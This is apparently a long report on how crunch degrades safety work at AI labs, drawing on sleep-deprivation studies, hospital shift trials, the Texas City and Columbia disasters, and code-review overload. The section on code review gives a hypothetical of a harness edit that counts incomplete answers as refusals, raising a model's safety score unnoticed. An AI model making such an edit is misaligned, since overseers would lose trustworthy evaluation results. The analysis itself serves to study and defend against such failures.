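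The team also found that lapses, moments when a person fails to respond to a signal, increased almost linearly with the total time the person had spent awake beyond about 15.84 hours a day. If time in bed equals sleep, a six-hour night leaves 2.16 excess waking hours, or about 30 over two weeks. Four-hour nights produce about 58, and eight-hour nights about two. The Codex sprint lasted much longer than two weeks, but there is no evidence that the relationship stays linear for that long.

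The participants were largely unaware of their decline. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then increased only slightly, and the ratings did not clearly differ between the six-hour and four-hour groups. This is arguably the most important result for a lab in a crunch. Managers normally find out whether an evaluator is fit to continue by asking, and even an honest yes is weak evidence after two weeks of six-hour nights.

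Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found that people differ in how vulnerable they are to sleep loss, and that these differences are stable, like a trait. A lab with a hardcore culture might therefore keep only the people who tolerate short nights, and its staff would then be less impaired than the averages imply. But it could equally keep people who only believe they tolerate short nights.

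A free weekend may not undo the effects of lost sleep. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* describes an experiment in which people spent five nights with four hours in bed, then had a recovery night of zero to ten hours. With more recovery sleep, they found it easier to stay awake and did mental work faster, but their sustained attention did not follow the same pattern. Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues (2018), in *Need for Sleep*, cite a study that matched data from wearable devices with the typing and clicking of over 31,000 users of Microsoft products. After two consecutive nights of less than six hours, people could take six days to regain their usual speed, though the slowdown was small, at up to 4% after one short night.

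### What a single night awake impairs

*Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (Dawson and Reid, 1997) compared the effects of sleep loss and alcohol on hand-eye coordination. The researchers tested 40 volunteers while keeping them awake for 28 hours and, on another occasion, while giving them alcohol until their blood alcohol reached about 0.10%. After 17 hours awake, the volunteers did about as badly as at 0.05%, the legal limit for drivers in much of Europe, and after 24 hours they did about as badly as at 0.10%. Someone who wakes at 7 a.m. has been awake for 17 hours by midnight, so the first comparison applies to an ordinary late evening in the office.

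A later experiment with 22 people added a placebo drink and four computer tests. Depending on the test, it took 20 to 25 hours awake to match the impairment at a blood alcohol level of 0.10%. Maruff, Falleti and colleagues (2005), in *Fatigue-related impairment in the speed, accuracy and variability of psychomotor performance*, accepted the idea of expressing fatigue as blood alcohol but considered the statistics in three such comparisons flawed. Practice can also mask the effect of fatigue, because people get better at a test by repeating it. Falleti, Maruff and colleagues (2003), in *Qualitative similarities in cognitive impairment associated with 24 h of sustained wakefulness*, controlled for practice and still found that the impairment after 24 hours awake resembled that at a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. The comparison with drinking gives a rough idea of the size of the effect, but the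 exact equivalents are too uncertain for a lab to use in setting a cut-off at a particular hour.

Sleep loss affects some abilities far more than others. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Julian Lim and David Dinges pooled 70 articles on people who had been awake for up to two days. The largest effect was on lapses in simple attention, at about 0.78 standard deviations. Accuracy on reasoning tests fell by only about 0.13, which was not statistically significant. *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules* also reports that people who had been up for 21 hours, into the early morning, were less vigilant and slower, while a rested group stayed largely stable through a 16-hour day.

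Tiredness impairs performance most on the simplest tasks. A likely reason is that a hard problem holds a tired person's interest, whereas watching for a rare signal does not. But reasoning tests usually have clear rules and one right answer, so they could easily miss other effects that Fucci and colleagues list from the medical literature. These include poorer divergent thinking (coming up with many different ideas) and persisting with solutions that don't work. A tired red-teamer might reason correctly about each attack but try ten versions of the same one.

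### Programmers without sleep

Fucci and colleagues ran what they believe was the first study of sleep deprivation in software development. They recruited 45 final-year computer science students at the University of Basilicata in Italy. The night before the test, 23 stayed up and 22 slept, for six and a half hours on average. Starting at 9 a.m., all 45 had 90 minutes to write a program that translates English into Pig Latin, a word game with simple rules for moving letters. The researchers then ran 13 hidden checks on each program.

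The rested students' programs passed 28.6% of the checks on average, and the sleepless students' passed 14.4%. The finding that a night without sleep halves code quality is based on this difference. The comparison excludes eight students who said they had stayed up but did not do consistently worse on a reaction-time test than when rested. Including them changes the drop from about 50% to 47%, so the result doesn't depend on the exclusion.

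The sleepless students also carried out 44% fewer development activities and were 44% less likely to follow test-first development, in which the programmer writes a test before the code that has to pass it. Neither difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing three hypotheses. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers also found that sleepless students spent about 54% more of their actions repairing errors such as mistyped names.

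The halving is less certain than it looks. The students chose their own group, because the researchers could not ethically force anyone to stay awake, and people who volunteer for a sleepless night may differ from those who don't. The two groups had similar grades and experience, which reduces this concern. Statistically, the effect could be anywhere from small to very large. The students were also beginners, with half a year of professional experience on average, and even the rested ones passed under a third of the checks. A program could fail a check because the code was wrong or because its author had run out of time. The experiment therefore shows that sleepless beginners got less working code done in 90 minutes, but it does not establish that they put more bugs into what they wrote.

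Evidence on professionals comes from the records of real projects. In *Do Time of Day and Developer Experience Affect Commit Bugginess?*, Eyolfson, Tan and Lam (2011) examined 222,332 commits (sets of changes saved to the shared code) to the Linux kernel and 31,098 to the database PostgreSQL. They counted a commit as buggy if a later commit with the word "fix" in its description altered lines that the earlier one had introduced. By this measure, about a quarter of all commits were buggy. Commits made between midnight and 4 a.m. were more likely than average to be buggy, and those made between 7 a.m. and noon were less likely.

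Nobody recorded how long these programmers had slept. A person who commits at 2 a.m. may have got up at noon, or may have finished the work at 5 p.m. and committed it later. Eyolfson and colleagues found that people who committed daily wrote less buggy code, and that those who seemed to work on Linux as a day job wrote buggier code. Differences in who is active at each hour could therefore produce a pattern without anyone being tired, and so could urgent repairs. The method also missed more than a quarter of the fixes. *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (2018), which reviews this line of research, notes that the results seem to vary between projects.

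Together, the two studies make it likely that very tired programmers do worse work. But they do not give an error rate that applies to an experienced engineer at OpenAI or xAI, whose code should go through review and automated tests before it reaches a user.

### Hospital trials of shorter shifts

Hospitals offer the best test of whether long shifts cause errors in real work. Resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) in American hospitals have traditionally worked shifts of 24 hours or more, and researchers have been able to assign their schedules at random and count the errors.

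The first results strongly favoured shorter shifts. In 2004, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues compared two schedules for interns (first-year residents) in the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. On the traditional schedule, interns worked about 85 hours a week, including shifts of 24 hours or more. On the other, they worked about 65 hours a week, in shifts of roughly 16 hours at most, and slept nearly six hours more a week. Observers followed the interns and found that those on the traditional schedule made 36% more serious errors (136 per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 100). The shorter schedule also used more staff, with four interns sharing the work that three covered on the traditional one.

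Two much larger trials found no such benefit. The FIRST trial (2016) randomly assigned 117 surgical training programmes either to keep the standard limits on shift length or to waive them, and iCOMPARE (2019) did much the same with 63 internal medicine programmes. In FIRST, 9.1% of patients died or had a serious complication in programmes that waived the limits, compared with 9.0% in programmes that kept them. In iCOMPARE, waiving the limits did not raise the 30-day death rate by more than the margin the researchers had set in advance.

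These trials are good evidence that a hospital can allow some longer shifts without more patients dying. They are much weaker evidence about exhaustion, because both groups in both trials had to average no more than 80 hours a week, and interns in iCOMPARE slept about 11 minutes less a day under the flexible rules than under the standard ones (6.85 hours compared with 7.03). Counting deaths also leaves out many errors, since nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors catch many mistakes before a patient comes to harm.

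The ROSTERS trial, reported in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020), studied residents in six paediatric intensive care units. Each unit used two schedules, one with shifts of 24 hours or more and one with shifts of 16 hours or less. The researchers expected fewer errors on the shorter shifts, according to the Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*. Residents instead made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the shorter shifts, compared with 79.0 on the longer ones. Errors went up at three sites, stayed about the same at two and went down at one.

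Residents on the shorter shifts worked fewer hours, slept more and performed better on tests of alertness, according to JournalFeed's *ICU Resident Shift Length and Effect on Patient Safety*. But each resident also looked after more patients, 8.8 on average instead of 6.7, and the units had more handoffs, in which one doctor passes patients on to the next. When the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per resident, the shorter schedule was no longer associated with more errors.

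That adjustment is a secondary analysis, and the units did not assign workloads at random, so busier sites may have differed in other ways. The new schedule also caused part of the extra workload, because when the same number of residents work fewer hours, fewer of them are on duty at any time. The adjusted result is therefore a guess at what shorter shifts would do in a unit with enough staff, while the unadjusted result describes what they did with the staff those hospitals had. In a statement quoted by the medical journalist Peggy Peck, the researchers said the National Academy of Medicine had recommended a decade earlier that hospitals should not cut residents' hours without paying for adequate staffing.

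The contrast with the 2004 trial fits this reading, since adding a fourth intern in that trial protected the others from extra work. However, this compares one hospital with six others, 16 years apart. On balance, the hospital evidence supports the view that very long shifts cause errors, and that giving each doctor too much work can cancel the whole gain from better sleep.

### The Texas City refinery explosion

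On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators restarting a unit had pumped flammable liquid into a tower for three hours without letting any out. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs the operators' working hours and decisions.

The operator at the control board had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, an 84-hour week. He slept five to six hours a night, about an hour and a half less than on his normal schedule, and the Board estimated his sleep debt at 43.5 hours. Colleagues had worked 31, 33 and 37 days without a break. When pressure in the tower repeatedly spiked, the operators tried to bring it down but did not ask why it kept rising. The Board regarded this narrow focus as a typical effect of fatigue and concluded that fatigue was a "likely contributing factor".

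The evidence shows only that fatigue likely contributed to the operator's mistake. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid in the tower stood at 158 feet, but the control room instrument showed 7.9 feet and falling. A back-up alarm had failed, and the glass gauge on the tower was too dirty to read. The operator was running three units alone, which BP had assessed as 10.5 hours of work in a 12-hour shift even in steady operation, and he had little training for a restart that went wrong. A supervisor who had left the site that morning phoned in shortly after 1 p.m. and also concentrated on the pressure, which suggests that someone who had not worked a month of 12-hour shifts could make the same mistake. A rested operator with the same instruments might well have missed the overfilling, though he might have wondered sooner where all the liquid was going.

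The operator's hours are nonetheless close to those that AI staff report, and his job of watching a screen for signs of trouble resembles on-call monitoring. The Board noted that American fatigue rules at the time covered pilots, truck drivers and nuclear plants but not refineries.

### An engineer or evaluator on a 90-hour week

Ninety hours spread over seven days is nearly 13 hours a day, slightly more than the Texas City operator worked. That leaves about 11 hours for travel, meals, family and sleep. For someone who sleeps six hours a night, the 2003 experiment's findings of growing lapses and poor self-assessment in its six-hour group should apply reasonably well. Being clever or devoted to the work is unlikely to help much, because the effect depends on time awake.

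The laboratory studies restricted people's sleep but did not make them work 90 hours, so they can't show what a 90-hour week does to someone who is fully rested. An engineer who lives beside the office, has no children and sleeps eight hours a night may be bored, hurried or less productive per hour during such a week, but the two-process model gives no reason to expect them to be short of sleep. To know whether its staff are at risk, a lab would have to ask how much they sleep as well as how many hours they work.

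The harm should also vary with the task. Sleep loss most damages the sustained attention needed to read hundreds of transcripts in a day or watch for alerts at 5 a.m. An automated evaluation runs the same way however tired the staff are, but a tired person may set it up wrongly or dismiss an odd result. Working out why a model behaved strangely is engaging enough that a tired researcher may do it nearly as well as usual, unless their first explanation is wrong and they can't give it up.

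These percentages do not carry over to AI labs. A tired student in Basilicata had no reviewer, and a serious error in intensive care can harm a patient within minutes, whereas a lab can often catch a bad change in a later check or undo it the next morning. Sending tired evaluators home also does not necessarily make a lab safer. In ROSTERS, each resident's load rose by about a third when shifts got shorter, and errors rose at half of the sites. In a safety team of three, the size of xAI's for most of 2025, sending one person home raises the load on the other two by half unless the lab also delays the launch.

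## How deadlines lead rested people to skip checks

Crunch can weaken checks through time pressure as well as lost sleep. Even well-rested people make more mistakes when they have too little time, because they decide on less evidence, and they may skip a check altogether.

### Deciding on less evidence

Faster decisions tend to be less accurate, a pattern psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes it in insects, rodents and primates. The usual explanation is that a person gathers unreliable evidence for each option until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. *Brain and Behavior in Decision-Making* explains that a lower threshold makes decisions quicker but less careful and more often wrong.

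Suppose an evaluator reads transcripts to decide whether a new model is more dangerous than the old one. Each transcript points to the right answer 60% of the time and to the wrong one 40% of the time. The evaluator stops when one answer is ahead by *k* transcripts. The chance of a wrong verdict is then

1 / (1 + 1.5^*k*),

where 1.5 is 60 divided by 40. With a required lead of six, the evaluator reads about 25 transcripts on average and is wrong 8% of the time. With a lead of three, the evaluator reads about eight and is wrong 23% of the time. Cutting the reading by two-thirds nearly triples the errors, although the evaluator is just as alert.

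*Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans* (Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis, 2016) tested how a deadline affects the threshold. Twenty-one volunteers judged which way a cloud of moving dots was mostly heading. They had unlimited time in one condition and 1.4 seconds in the other, where the penalty for a late answer was ten times the penalty for a wrong one. The deadline cut the median response time from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds and raised the error rate from 13.2% to 22.2%.

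The volunteers seem to have required less evidence under the deadline from the start, and even less as time ran out. The researchers estimated that answers given right at the deadline were no better than guesses. In the model that best fitted the results, people took in evidence at the same average rate with or without the deadline. That may not hold for every task, because *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks* cites several experiments in which speed pressure also changed the rate.

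Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014) explain in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* that people who want the largest reward should lower their threshold when lateness is penalized, and should start lowering it earlier if they are unsure when the deadline will fall. But Murphy and colleagues found that their volunteers lowered it gradually and so gave up accuracy sooner than they needed to. The best strategy was to keep the threshold fairly level and drop it steeply near the end.

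Judging dots for a second is very different from evaluating a model for a week, when an evaluator can ask for help or run a test again. The experiment is most useful for showing how penalties affect accuracy. The volunteers accepted more errors because they were penalized more for being late than for being wrong, and staff at a company may face a similar choice.

### Why checks go first

Everyone notices a missed launch date immediately, but a successful check is much harder to notice because the result is that nothing goes wrong. Skipping a check usually has the same result. If a test would find a serious problem in one launch out of twenty, someone who skips it saves several days and misses nothing serious 19 times out of 20.

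James Reason described an imbalance between the quick rewards of production and the uncertain rewards of safety, and it affects individuals as well as managers. A software developer quoted in StickyMinds' *Will Tighter Deadlines Improve Software Quality* complained that programmers had to test in their spare time and got into trouble for low productivity if they spent too long on it. The developer added that nobody "ever got a bad review for shoving out sloppy, unmaintainable software".

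Checks also lose time because they come last. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019), in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, reviewed 102 papers and concluded that time pressure most often affects testing and quality assurance, because testing absorbs the delays of every earlier phase. In a ten-week project that ends with three weeks of testing, a two-week delay in development removes two-thirds of the testing time if the deadline is fixed. In one survey they cite, 75% of 226 respondents mentioned time pressure as an obstacle to software reviews, making it the most common one. Other studies in their review describe developers under pressure dropping code reviews, small automated tests and documentation.

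The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls the general problem the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. In a 2009 book he argued that people can rarely be as efficient and as thorough as their work demands, so they constantly take shortcuts, mostly with good results. The habits that cause accidents also get ordinary work done on time, which makes them hard to spot beforehand. His examples include assuming that somebody has already checked a piece of work, or that somebody will check it later. In a model launch, a code reviewer might rely on the safety evaluation to catch a fault while the evaluator relies on the code review, so the fault gets past both even though each can have a reasonable excuse.

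### Austin's model of hidden shortcuts

In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001), Robert Austin of Harvard Business School showed why the obvious remedy of allowing more time may not be enough. In one of his examples, reported in INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), developers at a manufacturing company were hurrying to install software in a new plant, and a last-minute shortcut shut the plant down.

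The developers in Austin's model care about quality but fear that missing deadlines will hurt their careers. When a developer finds that a task can't be done properly in the time allowed, they must either ask for more time, and look less worthy of promotion, or take a shortcut, a deliberate flaw that the manager can't see. Time pressure in the model is the probability that a deadline is unachievable. Derek Jones, who writes about software research on his blog, presents the model as a game between two developers. A shortcut carries a penalty because it may harm the project later, and the penalty changes if both developers take one.

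A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the game works. Asking for more time costs a developer 10 points if the colleague appears to finish on time, but nothing if the colleague asks too. A shortcut costs 4 points, or 6 if both take one. Let *p* be the chance that the colleague's deadline is also unachievable. If the colleague always admits to being late, asking for more time costs 10 × (1 − *p*) on average. It is the better choice when

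10 × (1 − *p*) < 4, which means *p* > 0.6.

When deadlines are generous and *p* is 0.1, the developer loses 9 points by asking, and so takes the shortcut. The developer does ask when deadlines are very tight and *p* is 0.8, because the loss is then only 2 points. Padding the schedule to lower *p* from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the number of people who face the choice, but those who do still hide the problem, because they would be almost alone in admitting it.

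HRZone's *What to do when your staff miss deadlines* reports that Austin therefore advises setting deadlines that are almost obviously unattainable. If nearly everyone is late, being late is no disgrace, so nobody needs to cut corners to finish on time.

If the colleague hides problems, the colleague always seems to finish on time, so a developer who asks for more time always loses 10 points, while one who takes a shortcut loses at most 6. Taking shortcuts is then the better choice however tight the deadlines are. Jones notes that the game has two equilibria, outcomes in which neither developer gains by changing course alone. Tight deadlines therefore make honesty possible in this version without guaranteeing it.

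Austin's result is deduced from assumptions, including that the stigma of asking for more time fades when many people need it. This looks doubtful for an AI lab with a hardcore culture, where someone who asks for an extra week may look uncommitted even if everyone else is behind. The model also concerns deadlines for individual tasks, which a manager can extend quietly, whereas a company can't quietly move a launch date it has announced.

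Slack may work better if it isn't tied to any one task. Kuutila and colleagues describe a large software company that added buffer periods after several weeks of regular development. Coding stopped during these periods, and managers left the time unassigned, so nobody had to admit to being late in order to use it. Teams with these buffers kept to their schedules better and met their release dates.

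### Evidence from software projects and experiments

Kuutila and colleagues also tabulated the studies that measured how time pressure affected software work. Nine results pointed to lower quality and three to higher quality. Two of the three favourable results were far from statistically significant, but so were at least two of the nine unfavourable ones. Seven papers found that pressure improved efficiency, which here means finishing sooner or getting more done per hour. Two more found that pressure improved efficiency up to a point and then reduced it, and two found that it reduced efficiency.

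A controlled experiment by Mika Mäntylä and colleagues (2014), which the review includes, illustrates why efficiency and quality need separate measures. Students looked for defects in a requirements document, which describes what a program should do, and wrote test cases. Time pressure clearly raised the number of defects they found per hour and the quality of their test cases relative to the time spent. Students under pressure found fewer defects in total, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time if pressure had no effect (*p* = 0.342). The quality of the test cases hardly changed (*p* = 0.922).

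This is weak evidence that hurrying is harmless, because the experiment found no clear loss but did not rule one out. In another student experiment, by Mäntylä and Juha Itkonen, those who tested software by hand under time pressure found significantly fewer defects, though again they found more per hour. One difference is that this experiment restricted the time, whereas the later one, which found no clear loss, created pressure with a reward. People working for a reward can still slow down when they notice something odd, so the reward may have been a milder form of pressure than a time limit, which a launch date more closely resembles.

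Mäntylä and Itkonen suggested pooling the work of several hurried testers to use the extra efficiency. Together they could find roughly the same number of defects with 59% less effort, or 71% more defects with the same effort, although someone would have to sort out the duplicates. This makes sense for a company that can add testers, but it doesn't help a lab that keeps the same evaluators and gives them fewer days.

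In a safety check, the number of faults that remain matters more than the number found per hour. An evaluator might find eight of a model's ten faults in ten hours, but only six in five hours. The shorter deadline raises the rate from 0.8 to 1.2 faults per hour, but leaves four faults undetected instead of two. The experiments are therefore consistent with each other, because hurried people waste less time but still miss more faults.

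Studies of real projects are harder to interpret. Managers often suppose that moderate schedule pressure speeds up a project and severe pressure slows it down. *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003) reported this pattern for both project length and the amount of work required, with no significant effect on quality. Kuutila and colleagues consider the paper less trustworthy because it omits details such as the sample size.

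In the fuller study, *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, Nan and Harter (2009) expected the same U-shaped curve for both budget and schedule pressure. According to Kuutila and colleagues, the data from 66 projects showed this curve for budget pressure, but tighter schedules simply went with shorter projects and less work. Schedule pressure was also correlated with more defects relative to project size, and budget pressure with fewer, but these correlations don't account for other differences between the projects. The study therefore doesn't identify a safe level of schedule pressure or support the idea that pressure protects quality until it becomes severe.

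Time pressure may harm hard technical reasoning most. At one telecoms company in the review, people blamed it for 40% of defects overall, 70% of defects in algorithms, and only 17% of defects where a function was missing or wrong. Those figures depend on people's judgement of why they made a mistake, and a lack of time is a comfortable explanation. Still, in an experiment on database queries, students under pressure got no faster and wrote fewer correct queries.

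In an experiment that Kuutila and colleagues cite in their review, people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news and more likely to feel personally responsible for doing so. But pressure that lasts for months may work differently. In another study they cite, Leslie Perlow and colleagues followed an internet start-up for 19 months as it grew from four students to a company valued at $125 million and then went bankrupt. Quick decisions helped at first. Later, its leaders ignored valid objections because deciding fast had become more important to them than deciding correctly.

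### Columbia and the launch date of 19 February 2004

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examines how NASA's launch schedule affected decisions before and during the flight.

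NASA's space station programme was over budget and behind schedule in 2001. To regain the confidence of the White House and Congress, the agency planned to launch a section of the station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. The date was realistic when NASA chose it. Delays then used up the spare time, but NASA kept the date, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. By December 2002 the managers' own chart showed a most probable launch date between 19 March and 19 April, but the target was still 19 February. Managers planned to work through holidays and add a third shift, and they skipped or deferred some tests that they had previously called requirements.

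In October 2002, a large piece of foam had come off the same part of the tank during another shuttle's launch. NASA had classified every earlier loss it knew of from that spot as an in-flight anomaly, which meant it had to solve the problem or prove it harmless before flying again. This time managers rejected that classification and only assigned someone to find the cause. The answer was due after the next launch, and the due date later slipped to after Columbia's flight. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% probability that foam would not come off there again, but the Board later found that it had come off on roughly one flight in ten.

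The date also affected what managers asked while Columbia was in orbit. Linda Ham chaired the team that managed the mission and was due to help manage the next launch. The Board found that most of her questions about the foam concerned the next flight. If NASA's reasons for flying with foam loss were unsound, that flight would have to be delayed, and Node 2 might be late. Five days after Columbia's launch, she reread those reasons and told her boss they were "lousy then" and still were. She then asked the manager responsible for the tank to address them at a review for the next flight.

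Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing. Their software for estimating damage had been tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and they judged this piece to be about 1,200. Ham asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no. She never asked the team analysing the strike. NASA cancelled its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. Ham was also concerned that turning the shuttle for the pictures would take time from the mission's schedule.

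These decisions can be explained without tiredness, but the deadline isn't the only possible explanation. Managers had believed for years that foam could not seriously damage a shuttle, and Ham thought that nothing could be done about damage in orbit anyway. They might have refused the pictures even without a deadline. The Board concluded that the date influenced many decisions in the months before the launch, but said only that it "may well have subtly influenced" the handling of the foam.

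*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Admiral Harold Gehman, the Board's chairman, as saying that every manager denied there was schedule pressure and every ordinary worker reported a lot of it. The Board judged that the evidence favoured the workers. An executive's assurance that a launch date isn't affecting safety work is therefore poor evidence on its own, much like a tired person's assurance that they are fit to continue.

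### Normalization of deviance

NASA originally specified that the shuttle's tank must not shed debris. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many of Columbia's heat-resistant tiles that NASA had to replace more than 300. Engineers said they would have struggled to approve the launch if they had known about the debris beforehand. But the shuttle landed safely, and for more than 20 years no shuttle was destroyed by foam falling from the tank. Staff gradually came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. In 1992, NASA for the first time launched a shuttle without having resolved the foam loss from the previous flight. Ten years later, managers no longer classified a major foam loss as an anomaly.

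The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance". People depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. The next departure then looks small because they compare it with the new standard instead of the original. Vaughan developed the idea in a 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA lost in 1986 after repeatedly flying shuttles with eroded seals in their booster rockets. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that she largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia accident report that compares that accident with Challenger.

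Deadlines can start this process and keep it going. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, observed that engineers often can't meet both the launch schedule and the original safety criteria. People then use apparently logical arguments to alter the criteria so that they can still approve flights in time. But normalization doesn't require a deadline. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) points out that Vaughan looked beyond schedule pressure, the common explanation for the accident, and also blamed knowledge that stayed within separate parts of NASA and a habit of explaining away unwelcome test results.

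The mistake is treating a run of good outcomes as stronger evidence than it is. In October 2002, NASA staff argued that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. But if foam had a 1% chance of destroying a shuttle on each flight, there would still be about a 32% chance (0.99^112) of completing 112 flights without a loss. The clean record therefore didn't rule out a risk that nobody would knowingly have accepted.

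An AI lab has far fewer launches to learn from. Suppose a team skips a week of testing to meet a deadline, and the model causes no visible harm. The next schedule is a week shorter, and after a few launches nobody thinks of the week as missing. The testing may have been unnecessary, but a good outcome is weak evidence of that. Even if skipping it carried a 10% chance of serious trouble each time, ten launches in a row would go well about 35% of the time.

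## Reviewer load and the detection of faults in code

A sprint usually produces more code changes without adding reviewers. Reviewers can then be overloaded even if they are well rested and nobody is hurrying them. Researchers have been able to study this overload in some detail because review tools record how many lines people approve and when.

### What a reviewer does with a change

An engineer typically submits a change as a pull request, which shows the lines added and removed and describes their purpose. The reviewer reads the lines, works out how they affect the rest of the program, and asks for corrections. Once the reviewer approves, someone merges the change into the shared code.

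Code reviewers find more maintainability problems than malfunctions. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects from 32 reviews by professionals and students. About 75% made the code harder to understand or modify without affecting what the software visibly did. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports a similar three-to-one ratio in over 1,400 changes to two projects. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviews at Microsoft were less about defects than people expected and also spread knowledge of the code through the team.

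Reviewers have particular trouble when the changed lines look right and the fault lies in how they interact with code elsewhere, according to earlier research that Yang, He and colleagues (2026) cite in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*

This weakness matters at an AI lab because labs use software to change their training code, access rules, system prompts and the test harnesses that run and score safety evaluations. Suppose an engineer edits a harness so that it counts an incomplete answer as a refusal. The program still runs, and the model's safety score goes up. To object, the reviewer would have to know how often answers are incomplete, which the changed lines don't show. Nobody outside the lab uses the harness, so there are no outside users to report the bug, as there might be with an ordinary app. A faulty system prompt is easier to notice, but it reaches the public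 at once, as xAI found with Grok.

### How fast people can read code

The oldest figures come from Fagan's 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, which described formal inspections at IBM. About four people studied the code separately, then met to review it with a trained moderator. For systems software, such as an operating system, they covered about 150 lines an hour in the meeting. In one such project, inspections of the design and the code found about two-thirds of all errors reported during development. Teams found fewer errors after two hours, so Fagan advised limiting sessions to two hours and holding at most two a day. He also warned that unless managers scheduled inspections like any other work, teams tended to set them aside under immediate pressure.

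Fagan's most impressive result came at a much higher speed. At the insurer Aetna, a team inspecting about 540 lines an hour found 82% of the known errors in a 4,439-line business program. The right speed evidently depends on the code, and training code for a large model is probably closer to an operating system than to a business program.

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) examined review speed directly, using two sets of 371 and 246 programs whose developers had reviewed their own work. Speed significantly affected the share of defects found, even after the researchers adjusted for each developer's ability. At the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour or less, reviews found nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs but only a little over half of those in code.

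The most widely quoted limits on review size and speed come from a study at Cisco that SmartBear published in 2006. SmartBear sold the review tool Cisco used, so it had an interest in showing that quick reviews with such a tool work well. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises the results from 2,500 reviews by 50 developers. It advises reading at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, and no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It concludes that a reviewer who reads more than 1,000 lines an hour probably "isn't actually looking at the code at all". The study's reviews averaged 1,280 lines, over three times the recommended maximum, though a few very large changes may account for much of that.

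SmartBear measured defects found per thousand lines because the total number of defects was unknown. Reviewers probably read simple code faster, and simple code has fewer defects, which would make fast reviews look worse than they were. But AgileConnection reports that reviewers found about 15 defects an hour, and exceeded that rate only when they had fewer than 150 lines to read. If that rate holds at different reading speeds, someone who reads twice as fast finds the same number of defects in an hour, spread over twice as much code.

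### Unread changes, silent approvals and long queues

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, examined whether poor code review lets more defects into released software. They studied four releases of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, and counted the defects developers fixed in the six months after each release. In two of the four releases, parts of the program with a larger share of reviewed changes had significantly fewer defects. However, in one release of Qt, reviewers had approved every change to 222 of the 254 parts that had defects.

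The researchers then compared only the fully reviewed parts. Parts where more changes had gone through without any discussion had more defects in all three releases with enough data. Hasty review, at over 200 lines an hour, and letting authors approve their own changes each made a significant difference in only one release. The researchers estimated that self-approval could add up to five defects to a typical part of Qt, but this is a high estimate because their method rounds every fraction of a defect up to a whole one. Their measure of haste misses many rushed reviews because it uses the time between submission and approval, so a change that waited three days for a two-minute review counts as unhurried.

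A long queue also seems to make reviewers miss slightly more bugs. *Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) analysed 28,127 reviews from 2013 at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In 54% of them, the reviewer approved a change that developers later had to fix. That figure is probably too high, because Mozilla's system files requests for new features as bugs. Reviewers with more requests waiting missed more bugs, both across Mozilla and in each of its three largest modules, after allowing for their experience and the size of the change.

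Kononenko and colleagues' coefficients imply that doubling a reviewer's queue raises the chance of a missed bug by about one percentage point across Mozilla, and by three in Firefox for Android. Doubling the size of a change raises it by about seven percentage points. Together, all the factors they measured explained only 12% to 17% of the variation between reviews. Top-priority changes to Firefox for Android also tended to get worse reviews, perhaps because people rushed them, but this was not the case in the other modules. A count of requests is a crude measure of workload, since ten waiting changes might take an hour or a week. Still, the results suggest that a sprint does more harm by producing large changes than by lengthening review queues.

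### When a sprint doubles the changes

Suppose a team submits 30 changes a day of 200 lines each, and five reviewers have three hours each to read them. They must read 6,000 lines in 15 hours, or 400 lines an hour, which is already twice the speed that Kemerer and Paulk recommend. If a sprint doubles the number of changes, the reviewers must read 800 lines an hour or leave 6,000 lines a day unread. To read everything at 400 lines an hour, each reviewer would need six hours a day, on top of their own work for the launch.

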